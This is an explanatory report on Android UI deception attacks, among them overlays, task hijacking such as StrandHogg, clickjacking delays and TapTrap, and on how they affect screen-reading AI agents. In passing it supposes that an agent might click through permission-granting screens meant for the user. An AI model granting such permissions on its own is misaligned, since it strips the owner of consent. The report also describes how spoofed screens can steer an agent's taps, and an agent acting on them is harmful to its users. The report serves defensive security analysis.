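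In 2026, Google announced warnings about apps that use accessibility access to keep nearly invisible content on the screen and trick people into unintended actions. An accessibility service can therefore draw on the screen as well as press buttons, so limiting only the overlay permission is not enough. This may be why Google's recent restrictions focus on accessibility access.

### What the restrictions mean for agents

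Limits on which apps may draw overlays also protect agents. A malicious app that can't get the overlay permission can't use it to put a false button over the app an agent is operating, however long the agent takes to tap. People who run agents on their phones get this protection without changing anything.

The weak point is how apps get the permission. Most of Google's changes add steps for the user, on the assumption that having to find a settings page and read a warning will make a person think about whether to continue. An agent told to get a new app working may treat those steps as part of the job. The Android 15 rules require the user's confirmation, but they don't require a person to make the tap. It would be safer for agents to stop at any screen that grants a permission and leave the decision to the user.

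Agents also weaken the argument that an attacker needs both permissions. Fratantonio and colleagues thought that the user would soon notice something wrong if an app had only one. But if the owner has put the phone down while an agent works, nobody is watching the screen continuously, and the agent sees only its screenshots. An app that can change what is on the screen but can't press anything is also more dangerous if an agent believes what it sees and presses the buttons itself.

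This is a good argument for keeping agents away from some controls. Google's restrictions on accessibility services do that, though they mainly target malware. An agent that runs as an accessibility service is hard for Android to distinguish from a banking trojan, because both read other apps' screens and press buttons while the user does nothing. They differ in whose instructions they follow, but the operating system can't easily check that.

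Google bans such an agent from the Play Store if it plans and acts on its own. If the user installs it from a website instead, restricted settings apply until the user lifts them by hand. If the user has Advanced Protection on Android 17, the agent gets no accessibility access. Even without that mode, it can't read or press any control that a developer has marked as sensitive.

An agent that is shut out of a payment screen can still fill the shopping basket and let the user pay, which many people would probably prefer anyway. But it has to recognize that it has been shut out. Otherwise, it may mistake a protected button for one that hasn't loaded, and waste time looking for it or try something else.

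A greater concern is that the restrictions may push developers towards other ways of controlling the phone. An agent that works through the Android Debug Bridge is not subject to these rules, but it leaves the lasting opening that Zhang and colleagues objected to. Agents that phone makers build in can avoid both problems, which gives those companies an advantage over independent developers.

The restrictions may also hurt some of the people accessibility services were made for. Someone who can't easily use a touchscreen might benefit a lot from an agent that books a train for them. But Google's definition of an accessibility tool specifically excludes general voice assistants that help people with motor impairments only in some situations, and most AI agents would be excluded for the same reason. An agent built mainly for disabled people might qualify, but it could still have trouble getting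 into the Play Store because Google's ban on autonomous planning and action covers "any use" of the interface.

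## Activity and task hijacking, and limits on which apps may open a screen

An app that can't draw over other apps may still be able to open its own screen in front of them. For years, any Android app could do this without special permission, because alarm clocks and reminders have to appear over whatever the user is doing. In activity hijacking, a malicious app uses this ability to show a false screen, such as a fake login page, where the user expects the real one. Defences against overlays don't help, because the fake page is the top activity and the user's tap reaches it without passing through another window.

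### Working out which screen is open

The attacker's main difficulty is timing. A bank's login page looks suspicious if it appears while the user is reading the news, and Android doesn't reveal to one app which activity another is showing. Chen, Qian and Mao (2014), in *Peeking into Your App without Actually Seeing It*, showed that an app could infer the current activity without any permission, using a technique known as screen-state inference.

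Android inherited public files from Linux that contain statistics on every running process, including how much memory it shares with others. An activity normally fills the screen, so its image takes up a fixed amount of shared memory on a given phone, and shared memory use jumps when a new activity opens. The researchers' app watched for these jumps. To identify the new screen, it compared the victim app's processor use and network traffic with patterns recorded in advance, and considered which screens usually follow which.

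In tests on seven popular apps, the attack detected screen changes with more than 96.5% accuracy. For six of the apps, its first guess at the new screen was right 83% to 92% of the time. It did much worse on Amazon's app, where a menu leads from each screen to nearly all the others and stored content keeps network traffic low.

Chen and colleagues then hijacked four screens: the login and refund pages of the tax app H&R Block, and the address and payment pages of the shopping app Newegg. In 50 trials on the H&R Block login page, the fake page appeared on average 488 milliseconds after the real one began to open, without the animation that normally plays when the screen changes. The researchers thought this delay was short enough for the fake to appear before the user started typing, but they based that on their own experience rather than a user study.

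They did run a user study on a related attack, which secretly took a picture just after the user had photographed a cheque in a banking app. With 10 volunteers, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when the malicious app could infer which screen was open. Without that information, the malicious app had to keep checking whether the camera was free. The attack then succeeded about 80% of the time, and stopped the banking app from using the camera in 8% to 19% of attempts, which a user would probably notice.

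The obvious remedy was to restrict access to the public files, though the researchers worried that many existing apps relied on them. Rounding the figures, as others had suggested for similar leaks, would not have hidden jumps of several megabytes. Google restricted access to the files in Android 7. According to *Knock-Knock* (Patsakis and Alepis, 2018), this made the known ways of detecting the foreground activity useless. The paper's own attack avoided the timing problem by imitating a trusted app's notifications and waiting for the user to tap one.

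### Getting into another app's task

Task hijacking uses Android's task management to bring up the false screen at the right moment. Each activity has a task label, called its affinity, which developers could set to anything, including the name of another app. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Towards Discovering and Understanding Task Hijacking in Android* that a malicious activity with a bank's label could end up on top of the bank's task. When the user tapped the bank's icon, Android displayed the malicious activity, and the list of recent apps showed it as part of the bank's app.

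To find out how often tasks could be hijacked, the researchers simulated three apps, one of them malicious, with two activities each. They looked for every sequence of events that put a malicious activity and a benign one in the same task, then checked by hand that the sequences they reported worked on real systems. Their attacks worked on Android 3, 4 and 5.0, and most affected every app on the phone, including Android's own settings. One prevented the user from uninstalling apps by blocking the confirmation screen.

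Another attack abused the Back button. Suppose a bank's login page links to a tutorial video, which opens in a separate video app. The user watches it and presses Back, expecting to return to the bank, but arrives at a fake login page. The attack works only on apps that use certain features, so Ren and colleagues analysed the code of 10,985 Play Store apps with more than a million installations each. They found that 93.9% were exposed if the user chose a malicious video player or similar helper app, and 65.5% could be exposed even if the helper app was not malicious. The first figure overstates the risk, because it counts nearly any app that lets the user choose another app for a job, and the user still has to choose a malicious one.

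Google could not simply remove these features, because many apps used them. Among 6.8 million apps from Google Play and 12 other stores, 79% used the option to open an activity in a new task and 62% customised the Back button. Custom affinities were much rarer, but about 109,000 apps had an affinity that didn't contain the app's own name. Some of these apps had a good reason. For example, a call recorder joined the phone app's task to put its buttons on the call screen.

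The researchers suggested a setting that lets each app choose whether activities from other apps may share its affinity, with sharing blocked by default. This would have protected apps whose developers had never heard of task hijacking, but it would also have broken some add-ons.

### StrandHogg and its successors

Criminals were using task hijacking by 2017. The Norwegian security company Promon learned of it after several Czech banks reported money disappearing from customers' accounts, and a firm that works with the financial sector passed on a sample of the suspected malware. As Høegh-Omdal, Kaya and Ottensmann explain in *The StrandHogg vulnerability*, the malware used task affinity to show its own screen when the victim opened a trusted app. The screen could ask for a password or for a permission, such as access to text messages, and the victim would think the request came from the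 trusted app. Other apps, distributed through Google Play, installed the malware on phones.

Promon disclosed the flaw on December 2, 2019, the same day as Sheridan's *StrandHogg Vulnerability Affects All Versions of Android*. Another security company, Lookout, had searched its collection of apps at Promon's request. Lookout's *Strandhogg Vulnerability* (2019) lists 36 malicious apps that used the technique, including versions of the banking trojan BankBot from as early as 2017. The two companies are partners and sell protection against such attacks, but a sample from a real fraud investigation is good evidence that criminals used the flaw. Neither company says how many people lost money.

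Promon also found that all of the 500 most popular apps were vulnerable. This was unsurprising after the 2015 research, since the flaw was in Android and the attacker didn't have to alter the victim's app.

Accounts of when Google fixed it differ. Høegh-Omdal and colleagues wrote that they knew of no fix for any version of Android at the time of disclosure, and that Google had dismissed the problem's severity in 2015. Android Developers' page on the StrandHogg attack dates the original patch to March 2019 and the patch for a "more comprehensive variant" to September 2020. The accounts may differ because the first patch covered only part of the problem. According to the same page, Android 11 and later have the necessary patches, while on older versions developers can only partly protect their apps from the original attack.

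In May 2020, Promon disclosed a second flaw, StrandHogg 2.0 (CVE-2020-0096). Høegh-Omdal told SearchSecurity that it was discovered during an attempt to break a known defence against the first flaw. Promon's *StrandHogg 2.0* explains that the new attack didn't use task affinity, so a malicious app no longer had to list its targets in a file that app stores could inspect. The app could also attack many others at once.

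Google classed the flaw as critical and released a patch for Android 8 and 9 that month. Android 10 was not affected, but 91.8% of users had an older version. CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Android Devices (CVE-2020-0096)* (2020) warned that Android 9 and all earlier versions were vulnerable, so phones on Android 7 or earlier appear to have received no fix. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that neither Promon nor Google had seen anyone exploit the flaw by the time it became public.

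PHYjacking, published in 2022, extended hijacking from taps to physical input such as fingerprints. Some apps kept waiting for a fingerprint while another app's screen was in front of them. The user touched the sensor for the reason shown on the visible screen, but the fingerprint approved something in the hidden app.

### Who may open a screen

Since Android 10, an app with nothing on the screen generally can't open an activity. Android Developers lists pop-up advertisements, fake login pages, and tapjacking with see-through activities among its reasons for the restriction. An app that needs the user's attention is supposed to post a notification instead. If it tries to open an activity anyway, Android blocks the attempt and records it in the system log.

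This rule blocks the method Chen and colleagues used, in which a background app pushed its own page to the front. It didn't stop StrandHogg, which Promon found also worked on Android 10. In that attack, the user tapped a trusted app's icon and Android brought up the malicious app's activity instead, so the malicious app didn't have to open anything from the background at that moment.

The current rule has eight exceptions. An app may still open an activity if:

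- it has a visible window
- it is the keyboard currently in use
- the system is responding to something like a tap on a notification
- the user has given it the overlay permission
- it has a separate permission to start activities from the background
- a service with permission to start background activities is connected to it
- the home screen is opening it, for example because the user tapped its icon
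- the request comes from a core part of Android, such as the one that shows incoming calls.

The exception for the overlay permission is hard to justify on security grounds. A user who allows a chat app to show a floating bubble also allows it to replace the whole screen at any time, which few people would guess. This makes it more important to control which apps get the permission.

Some developers thought the rule was too strict. On Google Issue Tracker, the developer of an app for automating a phone by remote control asked Google to let users turn off the restriction. Google refused but pointed out that the final release of Android 10 had added several exceptions.

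Later versions restricted how apps can borrow another app's right to open a screen. An app can prepare a request, called a pending intent, and hand it to another app to send later. This is how a music player's notification can open the player. Before the change, the app that sent the request automatically lent its privileges to the app that had prepared it, so a malicious app in the background could open a screen if a visible app sent its request.

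Apps built for Android 14 or later no longer lend their privilege to open a screen when they send a pending intent, unless the developer opts in. Android 15 applied the same principle to the app that creates the pending intent, and Android 17 extended the sender's rule to a related mechanism that the earlier changes did not cover. Google now recommends a setting, added in Android 16, that lends the privilege only while the sending app is visible. Because the new defaults depend on the version an app was built for, a legitimate app that nobody has updated can still lend the privilege without its developer realising.

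The limits have also had bugs. *Restrict activity launch when caller is running in the background* (Pinelli, 2023) fixed one way of opening a screen that the check had missed. The flaw, CVE-2024-0036, came from a logic error, according to the official description that exploitDog reproduces, and the affected versions go back to Android 11. An app needed no extra privileges to exploit it, and the user didn't have to do anything.

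### Keeping other apps out of a task

An app can still interfere with a task it already belongs to, despite the limits on background starts. In what Google calls an "Activity Sandwich", a malicious activity sits below a legitimate app's activity in the same stack and opens a false screen on top of it. Android Developers describes two rules against this. Only the app whose activity is on top of a task may add another activity to that task. Only that app, if its task is in the foreground, may start a new task or bring a different one to the front.

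The rules are available on Android 15 and later, but only for apps that are built for Android 17 and whose developers turn the protection on. Developers can exempt individual activities that other apps need to open. Google describes the Android 17 change as "relaunching" the system, which suggests an earlier attempt did not last.

Ren and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2015, but they wanted the protection on by default. Google's opt-in approach avoids breaking add-ons like the call recorder but, as with the touch filter, leaves an app unprotected if its developer doesn't know about the setting.

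### When an agent is using the phone

Most of these defences carry over to screen-reading agents, because Android checks the app that is trying to open a screen, regardless of who or what is tapping. With the StrandHogg patches installed, an agent that taps a bank's icon should get the bank's real screen as reliably as a person would.

Since Android 10, most apps can't open a screen from the background. This limit probably protects an agent more than it protects a person. Chen and colleagues had about half a second to replace a login page before the user might start typing. An agent may take several seconds to act on its screenshot, so an app that could open a screen from the background would have far more time to make the switch.

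Blocking access to the public files also helps, but only against apps that have to infer what another app is showing. An app that the agent is already using doesn't need those files, because it can detect when the agent opens it and which of its own screens is showing.

If an attack gets past the rules, an agent is in a worse position than a person. Promon describes several clues for users, such as a login request from an app they were already logged in to, spelling mistakes, buttons that do nothing, and a Back button that behaves oddly. A model might spot the spelling mistakes, but it could easily treat an unexpected login page as the next step of its task. Promon also mentions a diagnostic command, run from a connected computer, that lists the visible screens and the apps they belong to. Few people would use it, but an agent that already works through the Android Debug Bridge could run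 it before entering a password.

PHYjacking doesn't transfer directly to agents, because an agent can't provide a fingerprint itself. It has to ask the user, who may not know what they are approving if they haven't been following the task.

The exceptions are a bigger problem because several of them treat a tap as proof that a person chose to open something. An agent's tap on a notification or icon presumably counts too, even if the agent misunderstood what it was opening. Android also has to let incoming calls through, so it can't stop an agent from answering one by mistake, as in the earlier example.

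The exception for visible apps depends on someone watching the screen. Google prefers to let apps open screens while the apps are visible because a new screen is then more likely to result from something the user just did. Qian and colleagues point out that an app can bring another app to the front without special permission. The limits still allow this when the first app is already in front. A person who sees an unexpected payment page appear will usually stop before tapping, but an agent still working from its last screenshot won't detect the page.

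## Delays and warning signs made for human eyes

People also press the wrong thing when a screen changes at the last moment, and browser makers have worked on this problem since the early 2000s. Their usual solution is a delay during which a new prompt ignores clicks, so that the user has time to notice it. Another approach is a security indicator, which shows the user which app is in front or what it is doing. Both defenses depend on a person watching the screen.

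### Why Firefox made people wait

In 2002, Jesse Ruderman reported to Mozilla that a website could get visitors to install software by opening the installation dialog just as they were about to click. His bug report, *pop up XPInstall/security dialog when user is about to click*, came with a game in which the player double-clicked a target. The first click opened a security dialog and the second landed on its button. Pressing a key at the wrong moment could have the same effect.

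Ruderman preferred to disable the button for about a second. Mozilla's developers also considered adding a checkbox or opening the dialog at a random spot, but he pointed out that neither would stop the keyboard version of the attack. He wanted the timer to start when the dialog came to the front rather than when the site created it, because otherwise a site could keep the dialog behind another window until the delay ran out.

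By mid-2004, Firefox disabled the Install button for three seconds, and Mozilla's older browser suite disabled it for two. Ruderman (2004) complained in *Race conditions in security dialogs* that many users wrongly thought the delay was meant to force them to read the warning, and that some set it to zero. Expert users were the most exposed, because they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected.

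Ruderman thought a shorter delay might be safe, but that it would be hard to find out how short. A fair experiment would have to slow people's reactions as an attacker would, for instance by giving them a complicated task.

### Testing the delay

In *Clickjacking* (2012), Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with 2,064 people recruited online. They compared the problem to a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, except that it affects a person instead of a program.

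In a double-click test, a window asking for access to the user's Google account appeared under the pointer after the first click. With no protection, 43 of 90 people (47%) granted access. The attack would probably have succeeded more often if the window had appeared faster, since it took more than half a second to appear for most of the people who did not grant access.

The researchers then made the window ignore clicks until it had been fully visible for a set time. They tried 250 milliseconds, the most common interval between the two clicks in a 1984 experiment, and 500 milliseconds, the longest interval that Windows counted as a double-click by default. The attack succeeded against 2 of 91 people with the shorter delay and 1 of 89 with the longer one.

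Requiring the pointer to leave the window and come back stopped the attack on all 88 people who tested it. Huang and colleagues preferred this to a delay, partly because an attacker could get around a delay by asking for a slow click. They imagined a site that claims to test how steady the user's hand is, and asks the user to position the mouse, close their eyes and click five seconds later. A screen-reading agent normally works in much the same way, because it clicks some time after it last saw the screen.

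The delay was one part of their proposed defence, InContext. When someone clicked a sensitive button, the browser would also compare a screenshot of the button with a clean copy it had drawn separately, and discard the click if the two differed. ClickShield later did something similar on Android. Other parts of InContext tried to direct the user's attention. In one test, a fake mouse pointer led 43% of people to turn on their webcam for a website. When InContext froze everything around the webcam dialog as the real pointer came near, this fell to 4%, about the same as with no attack.

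A fast clicking game was harder to defend against. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew about the half-second delay and showed a Facebook Like button about half a second before the expected click. Even with several protections in place, 54% of players clicked the button the first time their pointer reached it. Only 4% did so after the researchers added a wide margin around the button and a half-second wait each time the pointer entered it. Touchscreens have no pointer whose entry could start that wait.

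### When people see a button but don't notice it

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, used the main ideas of InContext in a draft specification. A browser would accept a click on a protected button only if the button had been fully visible for a minimum time, 800 milliseconds by default. In *Clickjacking Revisited* (2014), Akhawe, He and colleagues argued that this rule confuses being visible with being noticed. A person has to pay attention to the button and understand what it is before deciding to press it.

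They built five games that tricked players into clicking a Like button that had been in full view for at least a second. Each game exploited a different human weakness:

- When a false pointer briefly moved the wrong way, players corrected for it with a sudden jerk of the mouse. This worked on 99% of them.
- When players had to watch one part of the screen while clicking in another, 55% clicked the Like button.
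- When players had learned to click as soon as an object changed colour, 53% clicked as it passed under the button.
- When players had to click on a fast-moving object, 29% aimed too far ahead of it and hit the button.
- When players had repeated a series of actions until it became automatic, 20% carried on after the button appeared.

These figures may be somewhat high, because Akhawe and colleagues relied on a survey to exclude people who had clicked the button knowingly. Huang and colleagues had asked the same questions and stopped trusting the answers, because their logs showed that people who denied clicking the button had hovered over it for several seconds and then clicked it. But even the lowest figure is far above the 1% or 2% in the double-click test, so a delay that stops one trick doesn't necessarily stop others.

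The researchers thought a second, confirming click, preferably in an unpredictable place, was the only existing defence that would give strong protection, but they doubted that websites would accept the inconvenience. Four of the five games would also work on a touchscreen, where most of the other defences are awkward or impossible.

### Delays in today's browsers

In 2014, Firefox was the only browser that used delays consistently. Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, has since added one. Its *Add double-click protection to bubbles* makes small pop-ups such as permission prompts ignore the mouse and touchscreen for a short time after they appear, because a double-click leaves no time to read them. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* says that some prompts lack protection against clickjacking. It advises developers not to preselect the button that accepts, and to consider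 requiring more than one click.

Firefox's permission prompts now use a half-second delay, but Mozilla needed several attempts to get the timer right. Mozilla (2016) found that the delay on its download dialog was too short on Apple computers to stop a double-click. Mozilla's *Clickjacking to allow permission* describes a flaw in which the timer ran while another window hid the prompt, much the same problem Ruderman had warned about in 2002. Mondoo's *CVE-2024-2609* records another case in which the delay could run out while the user was in a different window.

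Firefox for Android had no delay on permission prompts until version 128, in July 2024. A researcher using the name fazim.pentester had reported the problem in *Fenix did not implement "enablement delay" on permission prompts*, and Mozilla rated it highly severe. Users could press the buttons immediately, according to the official record, MITRE's *Firefox Android missed activation delay to prevent tapjacking* (2024).

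Hazhirpasand and Ghafari tested browser prompts with a game designed to get players to turn on their webcams. It worked on 95% of people using mobile browsers, 72% using desktop browsers without protection, and 47% using a desktop browser with some protection. Each experiment had only 40 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but protection in a real browser was clearly much less effective here than in the double-click test.

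### Half a second against four seconds

The main problem for an agent is that these delays are far too short. Suppose a person double-clicks and a permission prompt appears just after the first click. The second click comes a quarter of a second later and has no effect, because the prompt doesn't accept clicks for its first half second. The person then sees the prompt and can decide what to do.

Suppose an agent takes a screenshot and the same prompt appears one second later. The button starts working 1.5 seconds after the screenshot. In published measurements of Android agents, the shortest observation-to-action gap was 4.18 seconds, so the tap arrives at least 2.68 seconds after the delay has ended. The tap registers even though the agent never saw the prompt.

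A half-second delay can stop this tap only if the prompt appears in the last half second of the gap. If the prompt is equally likely to appear at any moment during a 4.18-second gap, the chance of that is about 12%. The W3C draft's 800-millisecond delay raises the chance to 19%, and Firefox's original three-second delay raises it to 72%. To protect the agent every time, the delay would have to be longer than the whole gap, and slower agents would need even longer delays, but three seconds already annoyed Firefox users.

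A Mozilla developer pointed out in a bug report that users can't start to react to a prompt until they see it. An agent first sees the prompt in its next screenshot.

When a delay does block an agent's tap, the next screenshot shows the prompt, and the model can take it into account. The agent is also unlikely to fall for most of the tricks that Akhawe and colleagues used, since it looks at still pictures and doesn't chase moving objects. The exception is the game that got players to perform a series of actions automatically. They committed to the next action before they had taken in what was on the screen, and an agent does the same with every tap.

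### A sign that shows which app is in front

A delay gives people time to look, but a convincing fake may still fool them. In *What the App is That?* (2015), Bianchi, Corbetta and colleagues proposed a permanent sign for Android, modelled on the lock that browsers show for secure websites. The sign sat next to the Back button in the navigation bar at the bottom of the screen. A green lock with a company name meant that the user was dealing with a verified app, and a half-open yellow lock meant that another app was drawing over it. Anyone can copy an app's name and icon, so the company name came from the type of certificate that banks used for their websites.

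An app that fills the whole screen can hide the navigation bar and draw a fake one. As a defense, each user chose a small picture from a set of a hundred, and Android showed it beside the lock icon. A malicious app's developer could copy the icon but wouldn't know which picture the user had chosen.

The researchers tested the sign on 308 people, who used a simulated phone through their web browser. Each person opened Facebook four times and had to say each time whether they had used the real app. Twice they got the real app, once a fake login page without the sign, and once a full-screen fake with the wrong picture.

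| Group | People | Spotted both fakes | Recognized the real app both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Android | 99 | 8% | 68% |
| Sign, no explanation | 93 | 59% | 75% |
| Sign, explanation and warning of attacks | 116 | 58% | 73% |

The sign made a large difference, but explaining it and warning people made almost none. About a quarter of the people who had the sign also doubted the real app at least once. The conditions were favourable because the participants had just chosen their pictures and knew they would have to answer questions. The researchers acknowledged that people might become less alert over time.

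### Where the 42% comes from

Ulqinaku, Malisa and colleagues cite this study in *Using Hover to Compromise the Confidentiality of User Input on Android* (2017) as evidence that security indicators don't work. They write that 42% of users kept using their device normally despite knowing about the possible attack and having an indicator.

The study contains no such measurement. The figure appears to come from the group that had received a warning, in which 67 of 116 people spotted both fakes and the other 49 (42%) missed at least one. Bianchi and colleagues recorded what people believed about the app. They deliberately didn't count how many logged in, because in earlier trials cautious people had refused to enter their own passwords whatever the sign showed, but had been careless with made-up ones.

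The figure should also be read against the 92% of people who missed at least one fake without the sign. That comparison makes the study better evidence that the sign helps than that it fails. Ulqinaku and colleagues have a stronger case about their own attack, in which an overlay appears for only 70 milliseconds after a tap, when few people would be looking at a sign.

### Signs that are out of date

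In *Android UI Deception Revisited*, Fernandes, Chen and colleagues found a different weakness. The prototype checked the screen only once a second, so the lock could stay green while another app's window briefly appeared and disappeared. In automated tests with windows that lasted 0.4 seconds, the lock stayed green in 49% of attempts. The rate rose to 92% when the malicious app could predict the next check from information that Android has since restricted.

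Their solution stopped other apps' windows from interfering while the user was using a protected screen, and it blocked the attack in their tests. They argued that a person should have to check a sign only once, before starting something sensitive, because nobody watches it constantly.

Android has not adopted a permanent sign like this one. Since Android 8, it has shown a notification naming any app that is displaying over other apps. The notification also appears for harmless chat bubbles and screen filters, so people have good reason to ignore it. No published study seems to measure how many people notice it during an attack.

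### What software can check better than people

If an agent can query Android for the app in front, it can check before every step that this is the app it means to use, and it won't get careless with repetition. An agent connected through the Android Debug Bridge can do this with the diagnostic command that Promon recommended. The result comes from the operating system, so a malicious app can't change it by drawing on the screen.

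An agent that looks for a sign in its screenshot doesn't have this advantage, because a full-screen app can draw a fake lock. The secret picture wouldn't help the agent either, because Bianchi and colleagues kept it out of screenshots so that other apps couldn't copy it. The overlay notification may appear in a screenshot only as a small icon at the top, but an agent with access to the phone's notifications could read its text and the name of the app.

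The name of the foreground app doesn't show whether there is an overlay on top of it, so the prototype needed a separate check for its yellow lock. The agent also has to know which app to expect. Android gives each app a unique internal name, but that only helps if the agent has the right name for the user's bank app, not one taken from a lookalike.

The answer can also go out of date, as the lock did. If an agent checked the foreground app only when it took a screenshot, the answer would be at least four seconds old by the time it tapped.

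## TapTrap: an attack that used animations instead of overlays

When one Android screen replaces another, the new screen slides or fades in with a short animation, which helps people notice the change. The app that opens the screen can choose the animation, even if the screen belongs to a different app. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious app could misuse this choice to make people press buttons on a screen they couldn't see. The app needed no permissions, and the attack worked on Android 15 despite more than a decade of defences against tapjacking.

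### A tap on an invisible screen

The researchers demonstrated the attack with a game in which the player taps on bugs to collect points. The game opens another app, such as a browser, but makes it transparent, according to *TapTrap!* (2025) by TU Wien Informatics, part of the university where three of the four researchers work. The browser is now the foreground app and receives every tap, while the player still sees the game. If a bug appears where the browser has a button, the player presses the button when trying to hit the bug.

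In an overlay attack, the deceptive picture is on top and the tap passes through it to the app below, whereas TapTrap puts the real target on top of the deceptive picture. Android's tap filtering checks for other apps' windows above the target, finds none, and delivers the tap as normal. Revoking the overlay permission or hiding all overlays doesn't help either, because TapTrap doesn't use overlays. The limits on opening screens from the background don't apply, since the game is visible when it opens the other app.

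The attack could also target Android's own permission prompts, which Android relies on to stop apps from gaining sensitive access without the owner's agreement. The game could request access to the camera and get the player to press the button that allowed it. ScienceBlog's *Android Animation Flaw Lets Apps Bypass Security Permissions* also lists access to notifications, which can contain login codes, and the administrator rights needed to wipe the phone.

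TapTrap could target websites through Custom Tabs, which let an app show a web page in a browser screen within the app's own task. Beer warned Mozilla in *Animation-based tapjacking on Custom Tabs* that an app could trick someone into pressing a shop's "buy" button. Frame busting, which stops other sites from loading a page in a frame, didn't help because Custom Tabs don't use a frame. The attack could also get a website access to the camera or microphone, and the site kept that access afterwards because Custom Tabs share their permissions with the browser.

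Beer's report was about Firefox 131, which already had the delay on permission prompts. The delay presumably ran out while the prompt was still invisible.

### How many apps were exposed

Beer and colleagues analysed 99,705 apps from the Play Store, first to see whether anyone was already using the attack. They scored each app's animations for signs of malicious use. According to their reproducibility appendix, 28 apps had at least one animation that scored 50 or more. None of these apps exploited the flaw. This is reassuring about the Play Store, but the survey didn't cover apps from other sources, through which some Android malware spreads.

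The TapTrap paper also analysed the code of Android apps and found that 76.3% of them, about 76,000, were vulnerable. An app counted if at least one of its activities was vulnerable. That activity could be a page of opening hours or a payment page, so the figure is a poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do. It also excludes the risk from Android's own permission prompts, which affected people whatever apps they had installed.

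### A test on 20 people

The researchers tested whether people would notice the attack by having 20 participants play the bug game. TU Wien Informatics reports that the game obtained several permissions without their noticing, including access to the camera. Every participant missed at least one version of the attack, and ScienceBlog reports that this was true even after they were warned about possible security threats.

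All 20 participants missed at least one version of the attack. Some may have spotted all the others, but an attacker needs only one version that works. Although the group was small, a problem that affected all 20 people is unlikely to be rare.

TU Wien Informatics advises people to watch for the icons that often appear at the top of the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone. These icons appear only after the app has gained access. The user can then revoke the permission, but a warning after the fact doesn't help if the app has just wiped the phone. Most users also won't have a researcher telling them to watch for something suspicious, and the attacker can choose a fast game that keeps their eyes on the bugs and away from the top of the screen.

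### Fourteen months to a repair

The researchers reported the flaw to Google's Android team in October 2024, and also to the makers of Firefox, Chrome, Brave and Edge. Beer suggested that browsers ignore all touches until a new screen's opening animation had finished. Chrome adopted this approach, and Mozilla fixed the problem in Firefox 136. One Mozilla developer wondered whether a "high" severity rating was excessive for an attack that required a malicious app on the phone, but the rating stayed. TU Wien Informatics had reported by July 2025 that both browsers were safe.

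Android itself was still vulnerable. GrapheneOS, a security-focused variant of Android, started work on its own fix that month, after moving to Android 16. The new version, which included the fix, reached ordinary users on July 9, according to heise online's *GrapheneOS releases Android 16 in the stable channel*. GrapheneOS (2025) complained that Google had known about the flaw since October and had not fixed it. Google promised a fix in a future update and said it would act against any Play Store app that abused the flaw, according to Fox News.

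The repair arrived in December 2025. Google's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) lists CVE-2025-48621, a high-severity flaw affecting Android 13 to 16, but doesn't mention TapTrap or describe the problem. The connection to TapTrap comes from *ASB-A-266433089* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, which describes a possible tapjacking attack caused by an insecure default in the screen-transition code and links to changes in that code and in the dispatcher. Google's bulletin also lists a fix for a second flaw, which MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025) places in the same transition code and describes as a way to make people grant permissions unknowingly.

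Google may have known about the problem for longer than 14 months. Its fix carries a different bug number from the one it gave the TU Wien researchers, and the fix's number belongs to a report from 2023. That report is confidential, so it isn't clear whether it described the same attack or only a similar weakness. Either way, phones remained exposed for about two years or more after someone first raised the issue.

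### What Google changed

Google engineer Nan Wu wrote both parts of the fix in September 2025. The more important part, *When an opaque window has alpha < 0.5, don't let it receive touches* (2025), stops a window from receiving touches if the app has declared it opaque but Android is drawing it at less than half opacity. Wu reasoned that such a window is probably in the middle of a fade or other visual effect, which shouldn't affect where touches go. The TU Wien researchers had proposed something very similar, blocking touches during transitions in which the new screen is nearly transparent.

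The other part, Wu's *Backport Cut max duration for default transition to 1500* (2025), cuts the longest permitted animation from 3 seconds to 1.5. Wu called three seconds "way too long", particularly because of tapjacking. A related bug let some animations run for up to six seconds, and the researchers had found 61 different animations in Play Store apps that exceeded the limit. ScienceBlog reports that Google had earlier declined to fix that bug on the grounds that it didn't affect Android's security, which is hard to reconcile with Wu's concern about tapjacking.

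A shorter animation gives an attacker less time, but the touch rule addresses the cause. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either change.

The rule is also closer to what users need, which is for a tap to reach only something they can see. Overlays are one way to violate this, and Android had become fairly good at detecting them. But it checked for a window above the target, so it missed TapTrap, which made the target itself invisible. A defence that required the target to be visible would have stopped TapTrap even if no one had anticipated the attack.

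An earlier change to Android's code by Li, *Disable all input on ActivityRecord during trusted animation*, had already come close to such a defence. It turned off input during animations when one app displays another app's screen inside its own. Li knew of no case where anyone needed to use such a screen while it was still moving, and wanted to be safe if a trusted app later turned malicious. The same reasoning applies to most full-screen transitions. Chrome's fix likewise ignores touches until the animation ends, so it doesn't depend on how visible the page is.

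Blocking all touches this way would inconvenience people who know an app well. They often press the next button before the screen has settled, and their taps would be ignored for a fraction of a second each time. This may be why Google chose a narrower rule. GCVE's *CVE-2025-22417* (2025) also records a separate flaw in Android 14 and 15 that let an attacker get around touch filtering through the code that finishes a screen transition.

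### Would TapTrap work on an agent?

No published study seems to have tested TapTrap on a screen-reading agent. Qian and colleagues mention it only as an example of an attack aimed at human perception. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the timing of agents' taps and the design of the fixes.

Android's limits on animation length look much less useful for agents than for people. Qian and colleagues list how long five agents took to act after taking a screenshot. Two took between 4.18 and 5.58 seconds, and the other three took between 9.9 and 15.43 seconds. All five were slower than the old three-second limit, so an animation already running when the agent took its screenshot would normally have finished before the tap arrived. The six-second bug could have changed that only for the two fastest agents.

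These figures show that cutting the animation limit to 1.5 seconds does little about an agent's main weakness, the gap between reading the screen and tapping. A person playing a game might tap several times during a three-second animation, so halving its length removes many of their chances to press the wrong thing. An agent might not tap at all in three seconds, and the lower limit doesn't shorten its gap. The figures don't show whether agents are vulnerable to TapTrap.

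The new touch rule should work for AI agents too. The dispatcher applies it when a tap arrives, based on how Android is drawing the window, so it doesn't matter who is tapping or how long they took to decide. Neither the app nor the agent has to do anything. Like the overlay block, the rule probably doesn't cover an accessibility service's direct requests to click a button.

An agent could also detect some of these attacks by querying Android for the foreground app, which the 20 participants could not do. In the browser version of TapTrap, the browser was in front even though the screen showed a game. An agent expecting the game would get the browser's name instead and could stop. If it relied on its screenshot, it would be fooled as easily as a person.

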